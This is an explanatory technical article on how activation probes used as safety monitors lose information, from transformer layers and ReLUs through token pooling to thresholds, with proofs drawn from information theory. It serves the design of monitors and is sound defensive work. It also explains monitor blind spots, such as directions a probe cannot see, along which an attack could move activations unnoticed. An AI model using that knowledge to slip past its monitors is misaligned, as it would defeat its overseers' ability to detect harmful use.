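# Information loss in probes and monitors that read AI activations

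## Probes, monitors and the places where information can be lost

An activation probe is a small model trained to predict a label, such as whether a user's request is harmful, from the internal numbers of a larger AI system. Training the probe does not change the larger system. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted such probes to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

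Developers now also use probes as monitors. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system whose job is to flag particular behaviours in another model, usually a more powerful one. A second language model can do this by reading the conversation, but running it takes extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe with a decision threshold adds very little computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations while answering. However, any of the computations between the user's text and the probe's flag can discard part of what the text contained.

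### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, in a step called the embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the usual design, the decoder-only transformer, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. A final step converts the sum into a prediction of the next token.

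An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. A prompt of $n$ tokens yields $n$ activations at every layer. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, read the activations at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Information in such a model flows only forwards along the text, so the activation at the tenth token can reflect only the first ten tokens.

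The MLPs are where the word "nonlinear" comes in. A simple nonlinear layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ a table of learned weights and $b$ a learned offset. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to one matrix multiplication and could learn very little. The ReLU can also erase differences between prompts. A coordinate that is −1 for one prompt and −3 for another becomes 0 for both, and the layer as a whole loses the difference unless another coordinate still carries it.

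### A linear probe and a deeper one

The simplest probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag if $\sigma(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it.

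That method scores a single vector, but a prompt produces one for each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) bridges this difference with pooling, which combines many values into fewer, and treats it as a separate design decision. The designer can use only the last token's activation, score every token and average the scores, or train the probe to learn how much weight to give each token.

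Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fit most probes into a common sequence: a transformation of each token's activation, then an aggregation across tokens, then a single score. In a linear probe the first step does nothing. In a deeper probe it is a small neural network, $y_j = \mathrm{MLP}(x_j)$, with ReLU layers like the one above. An attention probe with a single head then pools as follows:

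$$s = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot y_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot y_k)}.$$

The vector $v$ gives each token a score, and the vector $q$ determines the token's weight $a_j$. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the scores, but the weights change from prompt to prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish two ways of enlarging a linear probe. The first is to increase its capacity by adding parameters, which helps when the probe's input contains the necessary information but the probe can't extract it. The second is to widen its input span to include more tokens or layers, in case the relevant activation never reached the probe.

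### From prompt to flag

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt. Nearly all of it is ordinary code, but 30 tokens in the middle are a request for help breaking into a company's network. Suppose also that each activation has 8,000 coordinates and that the probe reads one layer halfway through the model.

Information can first be lost inside the monitored model, below the layer that the probe reads. Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do by reading a component of the stream and writing back its negative. One reason to expect some deletion is that space in the stream is scarce, since a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The model was trained to predict text, and that training does not protect details that only a probe would need. Reading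 a lower layer avoids the later deletions, but the model may not yet have combined the 30 tokens into anything recognisable as an attack.

Information can also be lost in the choice of layer and token. With 80 layers, the prompt produces 80,000 activations, and a probe that reads the last token at one layer receives one of them. The last token comes after the whole request, so attention may have carried some trace of the request forward to it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe what a single activation holds of the earlier tokens as "compressed and filtered". A probe that read a token before the request would have no access to it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) consider a probe that reads two layers, at one token position per step of a model's reasoning,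 and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. They state that even a perfectly trained probe gives the true chance only if the activations it reads retain everything in the text so far that bears on the answer.

The probe itself then discards more information. A linear probe reduces each activation to a single number, its component along $w$, so changes perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score. A deeper probe keeps more numbers until its final weighted sum. The MLP probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues has a hidden layer of width 256, so in this example it would first reduce 8,000 coordinates to 256, and the ReLU would set some of those to zero.

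Pooling reduces 1,000 values to one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four fixed pooling rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted sum. In a plain mean, the 30 tokens have 3% of the weight, so the surrounding code can outweigh them. A maximum over token scores would keep the most suspicious token's score but lose the number and order of suspicious tokens.

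Last, the threshold converts the score into a yes or a no. If $\tau$ is 0.5, then 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same flag, and 0.49 produces none. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that this stage should be examined separately, because operators deploy a score together with an aggregation rule and a threshold. He calculates that if a harmless task offers ten occasions for an alarm, each with an independent 5% chance of a false one, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An operator who finds that rate too high has to raise the threshold, and the flag then misses genuine but faint signals that are still present in the probe's scores.

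Along the way the eight million numbers at the chosen layer have become one binary digit.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory gives a way of counting what such a chain preserves. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a label $Y$ whose possible values $y$ have probabilities $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that is "harmful" for 10 prompts in every 1,000 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because a guess of "harmless" is nearly always right.

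Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If an activation determines whether a prompt is harmful, this uncertainty is zero and the activation carries the full 0.08 bits. Suppose a monitor flags 5 of the 10 harmful prompts and none of the 990 harmless ones. Its flag carries about 0.035 bits about the label, a little under half of what was available. Accuracy doesn't show this loss, because the monitor is still right on 99.5% of prompts.

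No later step in the chain can increase the amount of information, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. The text itself sets the upper limit. An activation is a fixed function of the text that went into the model, so, as Gao proves, a reader with the whole text and unlimited computation would learn nothing more from the activation. (This does not apply if the model also received text that the reader lacks, such as a hidden system prompt.) A probe's advantage over a reader of the text is therefore convenience, because the monitored model has already done much of the interpretation and a very small probe can read the result.

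Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable with a photograph of a lion, printed as a picture and as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion quickly enough to run away.

### Three failures that look alike

A probe may miss the attack in the example because the activation does not contain the information, either because the monitored model dropped it or because it never reached the chosen token. No reader, however powerful, could recover the information from that activation, so the remedy is to read somewhere else.

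Information is often only partly lost. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) counts a property as encoded when the mutual information between it and the representation exceeds some small positive amount, then constructs a case in which that isn't enough. If a representation stores only the square of a quantity, a reader can work out the quantity's size but not its sign, even though the mutual information is well above zero. So it is safe to say that "the information is present" only about the specific thing the monitor has to report.

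A second possibility is that the activation contains the information in a form this probe cannot extract, in which case the remedy is a different probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines decodability relative to a family of readers and a tolerance for error, so a linear probe may fail to decode what a nonlinear one can. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the term "usable information" for what a specified class of readers can extract, and treats encrypted messages as the extreme case of information that is present but not usable.

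A probe can also extract the right answer on its training data but fail on other kinds of input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, gives a simple example. A probe is supposed to report the position of whatever object the robot has to pick up. If that object was a red mug in every training example, the probe can score perfectly by reporting the position of the red mug. The mistake appears only when someone changes the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and runs the same probe without retraining. Kramár and colleagues treat this kind of failure as the key remaining challenge for probes as a safeguard against misuse. Using a better layer or a larger probe may not help, because the fault can lie in training examples where the mug was always the target.

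All three produce the same symptom, a low score on a prompt that deserved a high one, and the literature has not always distinguished them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, quotes earlier researchers who took poor probe accuracy to mean that a property was missing from a representation, and others who hedged that it might be there but not in a useful form. A probe's failure is consistent with either explanation. If a stronger probe succeeds on the same activations, the information was there, provided that the probe was tested on examples outside its training set, since a large probe can memorise. Belinkov describes a check for memorisation, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe is retrained on randomly assigned labels. A probe that still does well must be memorising. Exposing the red-mug kind of failure requires test data that differ from the training data in the same way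 that real use will. Proving that information is absent is harder still, because a probe that has not been tried might find it.

The monitored model may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing as a research method. It matters little to an operator, as long as the probe detects attacks reliably.

### What a monitor ought to throw away

Reducing eight million numbers to one digit would lose too much information for most purposes, but a yes-or-no label holds at most one bit. Alain and Bengio give the example of a classifier that looks for lions in pictures of the savannah, which doesn't need to keep details of the grass or the sky. Similarly, a monitor for network attacks doesn't need to preserve the programming language of the surrounding code, the user's spelling or the topic of the previous question. It loses information that matters when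 a harmful prompt and a harmless one get identical scores, but not when two harmless prompts do.

A monitor is meant to report a label, so its fidelity is the degree to which its output preserves the activations' information about that label. An ideal monitor would preserve all of this information and discard almost everything else about the prompt. One can't assess fidelity before deciding what the monitor is meant to report.

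The decision about what information to keep is easy to get wrong, because the training label may be coarser than the probe's purpose. Subhnil and colleagues give an example from mathematical reasoning. A probe trained to predict whether a final answer is correct groups together problems the model can't solve, problems it would solve on another attempt, and attempts ruined by one bad step. An operator would want to respond differently to each, but the label doesn't train the probe to distinguish them. A monitor such as Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a language model that describes an activation in words, is at the other extreme. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the original activation, so nearly any lost information counts as an error.

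## What theorems say about stacks of nonlinear layers

A monitor needs to preserve information about its label, so the useful form of the data processing inequality is the one that follows a label through the layers. Write $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the input and $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_L$ for the outputs of successive layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Someone who knows $T_{k-1}$ therefore learns nothing further about $Y$ from $T_k$, and the variables form what probability theorists call a Markov chain, $Y \to X \to T_1 \to \cdots \to T_L$. For any such chain,

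$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T_1) \ge \cdots \ge I(Y;T_L).$$

The proof takes two neighbouring layers and splits their joint information about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;T_{k-1},T_k) = I(Y;T_{k-1}) + I(Y;T_k\mid T_{k-1}) = I(Y;T_k) + I(Y;T_{k-1}\mid T_k).$$

The term $I(Y;T_k\mid T_{k-1})$ is the information that $T_k$ adds for someone who already has $T_{k-1}$, which is zero. That leaves

$$I(Y;T_{k-1}) - I(Y;T_k) = I(Y;T_{k-1}\mid T_k),$$

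and mutual information is never negative. The equation also gives the exact size of the loss. It is whatever someone holding the later layer's output could still learn about the label from the earlier one.

If that amount is zero, $T_k$ is a sufficient statistic for $Y$, meaning a summary that keeps all the information its input has about the label. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018) gives the equivalent condition that $Y \to T_k \to T_{k-1}$ is also a Markov chain. A sufficient statistic can discard most of its input. For example, the number of heads in 100 independent tosses is sufficient for a coin's unknown bias, because the order of the heads adds no information about the bias.

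In a transformer, each link in the chain is the activations at all token positions in a layer, not a single token's activation. The last token's activation can carry more information about an attack at layer 40 than at layer 10, because attention in the layers between brings in information from other positions. A last-token probe that improves with depth is therefore consistent with the theorem.

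### Four inputs followed through three steps

Suppose an input has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The input then has an entropy of 2 bits. A ReLU first turns every −1 into 0. The next step adds the two coordinates, and the last step outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many bits of information remain at each stage.

| Stage | Possible values | About the input | About "first coordinate positive" | About "both positive" |
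|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four pairs of ±1 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After the ReLU | four pairs of 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After the sum | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| After the threshold | 0, 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The ReLU loses no information here because the four inputs still have four different outputs. Invertible maps preserve mutual information, as Shwartz-Ziv (2021) notes in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, so a noiseless step can lose information only by mapping different inputs to the same output.

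Khadivi, Tandon and Ramakrishnan (2016) prove in *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks* that, for discrete inputs and noiseless layers, the drop in information about the input equals the average uncertainty about which of the values merged into the same output occurred. In the example, the sum is 1 half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about which coordinate was positive, so summing loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. The threshold then merges the sums 0 and 1. One of these occurs three quarters of the time, and 1 is twice as likely as 0, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the threshold loses another 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits.

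The same steps affect the two labels differently. A sum of 0 or 2 determines whether the first coordinate was positive, but a sum of 1 leaves the odds even, so half the information about that label is lost. After the threshold, an output of 1 still means the first coordinate was positive, while an output of 0 leaves a one-in-three chance that it was. For the label "both positive", the sum is a sufficient statistic and so is the final digit. The network drops 1.19 bits about its input without losing any information about this label.

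Liu, Qin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* that a network preserves everything about its input only if it is invertible. This is correct for discrete inputs, and it matters for their task, image restoration, because the network has to reproduce fine detail. A monitor only has to preserve its label, so invertibility is too strict a standard for it.

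### When a ReLU layer is injective

The ReLU in the example would have given (−1, −1) and (−3, −3) the same output, but the second input never occurred. A layer is injective if it gives different outputs for any two different possible inputs. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) found exactly when a layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs is injective. Each output has a row of weights $w_i$, which is active at $x$ if $w_i \cdot x \ge 0$. The layer is injective if and only if, at every $x$, the active rows span the input space, meaning that every vector in that space is a weighted sum of active rows. An earlier criterion by Bruna and colleagues was slightly wrong because of rows where $w_i \cdot x = 0$. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) shows that the two criteria agree if those rows count as active.

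Half of the reason is that if the active rows at $x$ do not span the space, the layer cannot distinguish $x$ from some nearby points. In that case, some direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the active rows, so a small step along $u$ leaves their outputs unchanged. The inactive rows' values stay below zero, so their outputs remain 0.

For the other half, suppose that two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ give the same output. Any row active at their midpoint has the same value at $x$ and $x'$. If either value is positive, the two must be equal because the outputs match. If neither is positive, both must be zero because their average is at least zero. Every such row is therefore perpendicular to $x - x'$, so these rows cannot span the space. The same argument works with offsets $b_i$ if "active" means $w_i \cdot x + b_i \ge 0$.

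The condition implies that an injective layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. If $x$ is not perpendicular to any row, at least $n$ rows must be active at $x$, since fewer could not span $n$ dimensions. At $-x$, the active and inactive rows swap, and again at least $n$ must be active. The two groups do not overlap, so $m \ge 2n$. Offsets do not change the count because they are negligible far from the origin. In one dimension, storing only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ loses every negative value, but storing $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as well preserves $x$ exactly.

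Exactly $2n$ outputs suffice only if the rows come in opposed pairs like these. Layers with random weights need more. For independent Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues prove that as the layer grows with $m/n$ fixed, the probability that it is injective tends to 0 if $m/n$ is 3.3 or less and to 1 if it is 10.5 or more. Their proof does not settle the ratios in between. They also cite an earlier result that a random layer with a ratio of 2.1 can, with high probability, be inverted around any one given point. The two results are compatible because about half the rows are active at a typical point, which at 2.1 is just over $n$, but some points will have too few active rows.

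The typical transformer MLP has four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, which is above the minimum of two but inside the undecided range for random weights. Trained weights are far from random, so the Gaussian thresholds are only a rough guide. Even if a layer is not injective on the whole space, it can still map all the inputs that actually occur to different outputs, as the ReLU did in the four-state example. Because a block only adds to the residual stream, a value that the ReLU sets to zero may still be present in the stream.

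Injectivity can also be worth very little. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With a factor of 0.001, the inputs −1 and −3 become −0.001 and −0.003. The map is injective, but the margin between the two values has shrunk from 2 to 0.002, and a small amount of noise would make them indistinguishable. Puthawala and colleagues prove that any ReLU layer meeting their condition has a constant $C > 0$ such that

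$$\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx') \rVert \ge C\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The constant depends on the direction in which the active rows are weakest. If it is tiny, the layer preserves the information only for a reader with very precise numbers.

### Directions a probe cannot see

A probe is usually much narrower than the activations it reads, which puts injectivity out of the question. Take a probe whose first layer maps 4,096 coordinates to 100. Its weight matrix has 100 rows, and 100 rows can span at most 100 dimensions. At least 3,996 independent directions $u$ therefore satisfy $Wu = 0$, and for each of them

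$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W(x+u)+b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

Moving an activation any distance along any of these directions does not change the probe's score. Later layers cannot recover this information, because their inputs are the same whether or not the activation has moved. Attention across tokens cannot recover it either, because the first layer removes the same 3,996 directions from every token's activation.

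The ReLU loses more information. It has 100 outputs for the 100 remaining dimensions, half of what injectivity would require. If 40 of the 100 units are positive at some activation and the other 60 are below zero, small changes to the activation can affect the score along at most 40 directions, and at least 4,056 are locally invisible. Unlike in a linear probe, the visible directions vary from one activation to the next.

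A linear probe ignores 4,095 directions out of 4,096 and can still be perfect. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations follow Gaussian distributions with different centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ but the same covariance $\Sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = w\cdot x + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The single number $w \cdot x$ is a sufficient statistic, so the components of $x$ perpendicular to $w$ add no information about the label. If the two classes have different covariances, the log-odds also contain squares and products of coordinates, and a linear probe loses information.

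The number of invisible directions depends on the probe's shape and does not measure how many bits about a label are lost. These directions do limit what retraining the later layers can achieve. If a new kind of attack moves activations only along directions that the first layer removes, an operator has to retrain the first layer too.

### Whether information must shrink at every layer

The data processing inequality allows a layer to lose nothing, so it gives no reason by itself to expect late layers to be poor in information. A strong data processing inequality supplies a rate. For a step from $V$ to $W$, it gives a factor $\eta < 1$ such that

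$$I(U;W) \le \eta\, I(U;V)$$

for every variable $U$ that influences $W$ only through $V$. The simplest example is a step that replaces $V$ with a blank 10% of the time, at random, and otherwise passes it on intact. Exactly 90% of the information survives, whatever $U$ is. After twenty such steps with independent blanks, $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, is left.

Zhang and colleagues claim that ordinary deep networks behave in this way. They define a contraction layer as one that causes information loss, and argue that this includes any layer whose weight matrix has a rank below its number of inputs, such as convolutional and pooling layers. Their corollary is that each contraction layer multiplies the information between the training set, as transformed by the layers so far, and the classifier on top of the network by a factor below 1. They conclude that with enough contraction layers the final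 features lose all predictive information, and a classifier trained on them does no better than guessing. If that were true, it would be a concern for anyone probing the late layers of an 80-layer model.

The argument has a gap. To show that a low-rank layer contracts, Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning as for the invisible directions above: some vector $u$ has $Wu = 0$, so different inputs share an output. They then call the mapping noisy, on the ground that nobody can recover the input perfectly, and apply the strong inequality. But a noiseless map that merges inputs is not a noisy one. Take any noiseless map $f$ whose output varies, and let $U = f(V)$. Then

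$$I(U;f(V)) = H(U) = I(U;V) > 0,$$

and no factor below 1 can hold for this $U$. "Both positive" in the four-state example is such a variable. It passes through the sum and the threshold, both of which merge inputs, without losing anything.

Adding more layers does not fix the argument. Consider a layer that keeps the first of two coordinates, sets the second to zero and applies a ReLU. Its matrix has rank 1 and two inputs, so it counts as a contraction layer. A stack of one hundred such layers still preserves the full bit about whether the first coordinate was positive, because the layers after the first leave its output unchanged.

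The corollary fails even for the quantity it was meant to cover. To train a probe, one freezes the network's layers and trains only a classifier $h$ on the last layer's features $T_L$. The training set $S$ then affects $h$ only through $T_L$, so $I(S;h) \le I(T_L;h)$. The features are computed from $S$, so $I(T_L;h) \le I(S;h)$. The two quantities are therefore equal, and every layer in between has a factor of exactly 1, however many inputs it merges.

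Geometric decay would follow if each layer added random noise with a factor below 1, as the blanks do, or if an extra assumption excluded labels such as $U = f(V)$. Depth alone guarantees neither condition. Training a classifier works against decay, since it optimizes the network's features to be informative about the label.

### Infinite information, and what noise and rounding change

Measuring how much a layer retains about its whole input, rather than about a label, raises a different problem because the amount can be infinite. Suppose that $X$ is a real number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a layer's output $T$ is equal to $X$. The first $k$ binary digits of $T$ give $k$ bits about $X$. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so $I(X;T) = \infty$.

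A lossy layer can also have infinite mutual information with its input. If $X$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a ReLU sends half of all inputs to 0 but leaves the other half unchanged, so the mutual information is still infinite. In general, the mutual information between a continuous input and a noiseless layer is infinite whenever part of the output varies continuously with the input. It is finite if the layer can output only finitely many values, as a threshold does. The same problem affects the continuous half of the argument by Liu and colleagues. They correctly point out that an invertible network preserves $I(X;X)$, but for a continuous input $I(X;X)$ is infinite, and so is the mutual information for the lossy ReLU.

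Information about a label does not have this problem, because $I(Y;T)$ can never exceed $H(Y)$.

Rounding makes the information about the input finite. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rounded down to tenths carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Rounded to hundredths, it carries 6.64 bits. Adding noise has a similar effect. If the activation is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

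$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 3.33 bits. Multiplying the activation by ten before adding the same noise raises the figure to 6.64 bits, even though multiplying by ten is invertible and so neither creates nor destroys information. Any figure in bits for a trained network's information about its input therefore depends on both the network and the noise or bin width the experimenter chose.

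Language models are a special case because their prompts are discrete. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has at most about 16,600 bits of entropy, so the activations can hold only a finite amount of information about it. If no two prompts produce the same activation, exact arithmetic preserves all of this information, however close together the activations are. But real computers store activations with limited precision, often 16 bits per coordinate, so whether two prompts remain distinguishable depends on how far apart their activations are.

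### From lost bits to lost accuracy

An operator cares about errors, and Fano's inequality connects them with bits. Suppose that a monitor is wrong with probability $e$ about a yes-or-no label. The inequality limits how uncertain the label can be for someone who has the monitor's input $T$:

$$H(Y\mid T) \le h(e), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The monitor's input must therefore have carried at least $H(Y) - h(e)$ bits about the label. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates this minimum for a binary label whose two values are equally likely. It is 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 for 90% and 0.919 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy raises the minimum by more than three times as much as going from 50% to 70%.

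The inequality can also be used in reverse, to get a minimum error rate from the amount of information left. In the four-state example, the sum retains 0.5 bits about whether the first coordinate was positive, so any reader of the sum must be wrong at least 11% of the time. The best possible reader is wrong 25% of the time, because half the time it has to guess between two equally likely answers. The best reader's error rate also has an upper limit of $H(Y \mid T)/2$, because $h(p)$ is at least twice the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. In this example, that limit is exactly 25%.

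The threshold then destroys another 0.19 bits about the same label, but the best error rate remains 25%, so losing information does not always reduce accuracy. The loss does make it harder to know when to trust the answer. Someone reading the sum can be certain of the label half the time, while someone reading the final digit can be certain only a quarter of the time. This would affect a monitor that refers doubtful cases to a second check, even though its raw accuracy would not show the difference.

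In the earlier example, where 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful, a monitor that never raises a flag is 99% accurate, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum of zero bits of information for that accuracy. Halving the error rate to 0.5% requires at least 0.035 bits, almost exactly the amount carried by the monitor that caught 5 of the 10 harmful prompts.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe, gives a similar guarantee without going through accuracy. It is the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use it to measure whether image models represent which features belong to which object. They prove that the expected loss equals $H(Y\mid T)$, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains given the representation $T$, plus a nonnegative term for the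 probe's own error. An evenly split binary label has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a loss of 0.3 bits on held-out examples shows, up to sampling error, that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. By the data processing inequality, every complete earlier layer carries at least as much. A high loss does not show that the information is missing, because the probe's own error could be responsible.

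Anwar and colleagues also compare a monitor that reads activations with one that reads only the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Both are ideal, in that they compute the true probability of the label from whatever they see. Let $P$ be the prompt, $R$ the written reasoning and $A$ the activations. The text monitor sees $P$ and $R$, and the activation monitor sees all three. The difference in accuracy satisfies

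$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}_{P,R,A} - \mathrm{Acc}_{P,R} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;A\mid P,R)},$$

with the information in nats, each of which is 1.44 bits. The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can ignore evidence that does not help. For the upper limit, consider how far seeing $A$ shifts the probabilities of the labels. The probability of the best guess cannot rise by more than the total shift. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the shift by the square root of twice a divergence between the old and new probabilities, and the average of that divergence is the mutual information.

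Because of the square root in the bound, a small amount of extra information could matter a good deal. With 0.005 nats, the bound allows a total shift in probabilities of up to 10 percentage points. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability of any one label can rise by at most half of that, or 5 points. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual advantage may be smaller.

If the activations cover only the prompt and the reasoning, Gao's result implies that an ideal reader of those texts learns nothing new from the activations. Then $I(Y;A\mid P,R) = 0$, and the two monitors tie. The difference can be positive only if the activations reflect something the text monitor lacks, such as the final answer as the model writes it.

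## What pooling keeps and what it discards

Pooling nearly always maps some different inputs to the same output, and in image networks this is deliberate. These networks typically slide a feature detector, such as one for vertical edges, across a picture and record its output at every position. A pooling layer then replaces each small region of outputs with their mean or maximum. If the four outputs in a region are 0, 8, 0 and 0, the maximum is 8 and the mean is 2. Moving the 8 to another corner of the region changes neither, so the network responds the same way when the edge shifts by a pixel. Four outputs of 2 would also have a mean of 2, and four outputs of 8 would also have a maximum of 8.

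### Recovering position from redundant pools

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, describe pooling as keeping the "what" and throwing away the "where". They show that the "where" is often recoverable if there are enough different pools. For example, suppose exactly one of four positions is active. Two pools covering positions 1–2 and 3–4 leave two candidates. Three overlapping pools covering 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 identify the position exactly, because each position activates a different set of pools. Position 1 activates only the first pool, position 2 the first two, position 3 the last two, and position 4 only the last.

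Their general result concerns a layer that takes an input $x$ with $N$ coordinates, computes weighted sums $f_j \cdot x$, divides these sums into $K$ pools of equal size, and outputs one number per pool:

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{pool}} |f_j \cdot x|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the pool size times the mean of the absolute values, and as $p$ goes to infinity it becomes their maximum. If the weights are random Gaussians, then with probability 1 the outputs determine $x$, except for its overall sign, when $K \ge 4N$ for the mean and the maximum, or $K \ge 2N-1$ for $p=2$. The sign is lost because $x$ and $-x$ have the same absolute values. Pool size affects the margin between different inputs, and so how much noise the recovery tolerates, but not whether recovery is possible.

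Real images can be recovered from fewer pools than this. Bruna and colleagues reduced pictures of handwritten digits to 100 coordinates and reconstructed them exactly from 130 pooled values, starting the search from training images with similar pooled values. The theorem requires at least 199 because it covers every possible input, and digits are only a narrow family of inputs. On photograph patches with 256 coordinates, 330 pooled values gave an average squared cosine of 0.97 between the recovered patch and the original, where 1 is perfect. A standard recovery algorithm without training images reached 0.39.

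A probe that pools over tokens has far less redundancy than this. For the eight million numbers in the earlier 1,000-token example, the guarantee for maximum pooling would require 32 million pools. A linear probe has only one pool, so we have to judge its pooling rule by whether it keeps the information needed to predict the label.

### Formulas for pooling over tokens

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ out of $n$, and $s_j = w \cdot x_j$ is that token's score. The table lists the rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared, followed by the covariance rule as Sarfati and colleagues define it. The last column describes differences between prompts that the rule cannot detect.

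| Rule | Pooled value | Differences it cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Any change to earlier activations that leaves the last one unchanged |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | Order; one high score or several slightly raised ones with the same total |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | Order; one token at the peak score or a hundred; anything below the peak |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, with $a_j \propto e^{s_j/\phi}$ | Order; repetition of every score |
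| Attention | $\sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j)$, with $a_j \propto e^{q \cdot x_j}$ | Order; repetition of every activation |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | Position of the best window; how many windows score as high |
| Covariance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (L^\top x_j)(R^\top x_j)^\top$ | Order; repetition of every activation |

The temperature $\phi$ sets how strongly the softmax-weighted rule favours high scores. A very large $\phi$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the maximum. Under the attention rule, a token can receive a large weight without a high score, because $q$ and $v$ are separate. A version by EleutherAI, a research group, adds a learned position term to the weights, so the probe can partly account for a token's position.

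Several published probes combine these rules. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues has several heads, each with its own vector $v$, and adds up the maximum score from each head. They also test an exponential moving average, where each token's running score is the average of its own score and the previous running score, and the probe's output is the highest running score. Unlike a plain mean, this rule depends on token order, because each running score gives more weight to recent tokens.

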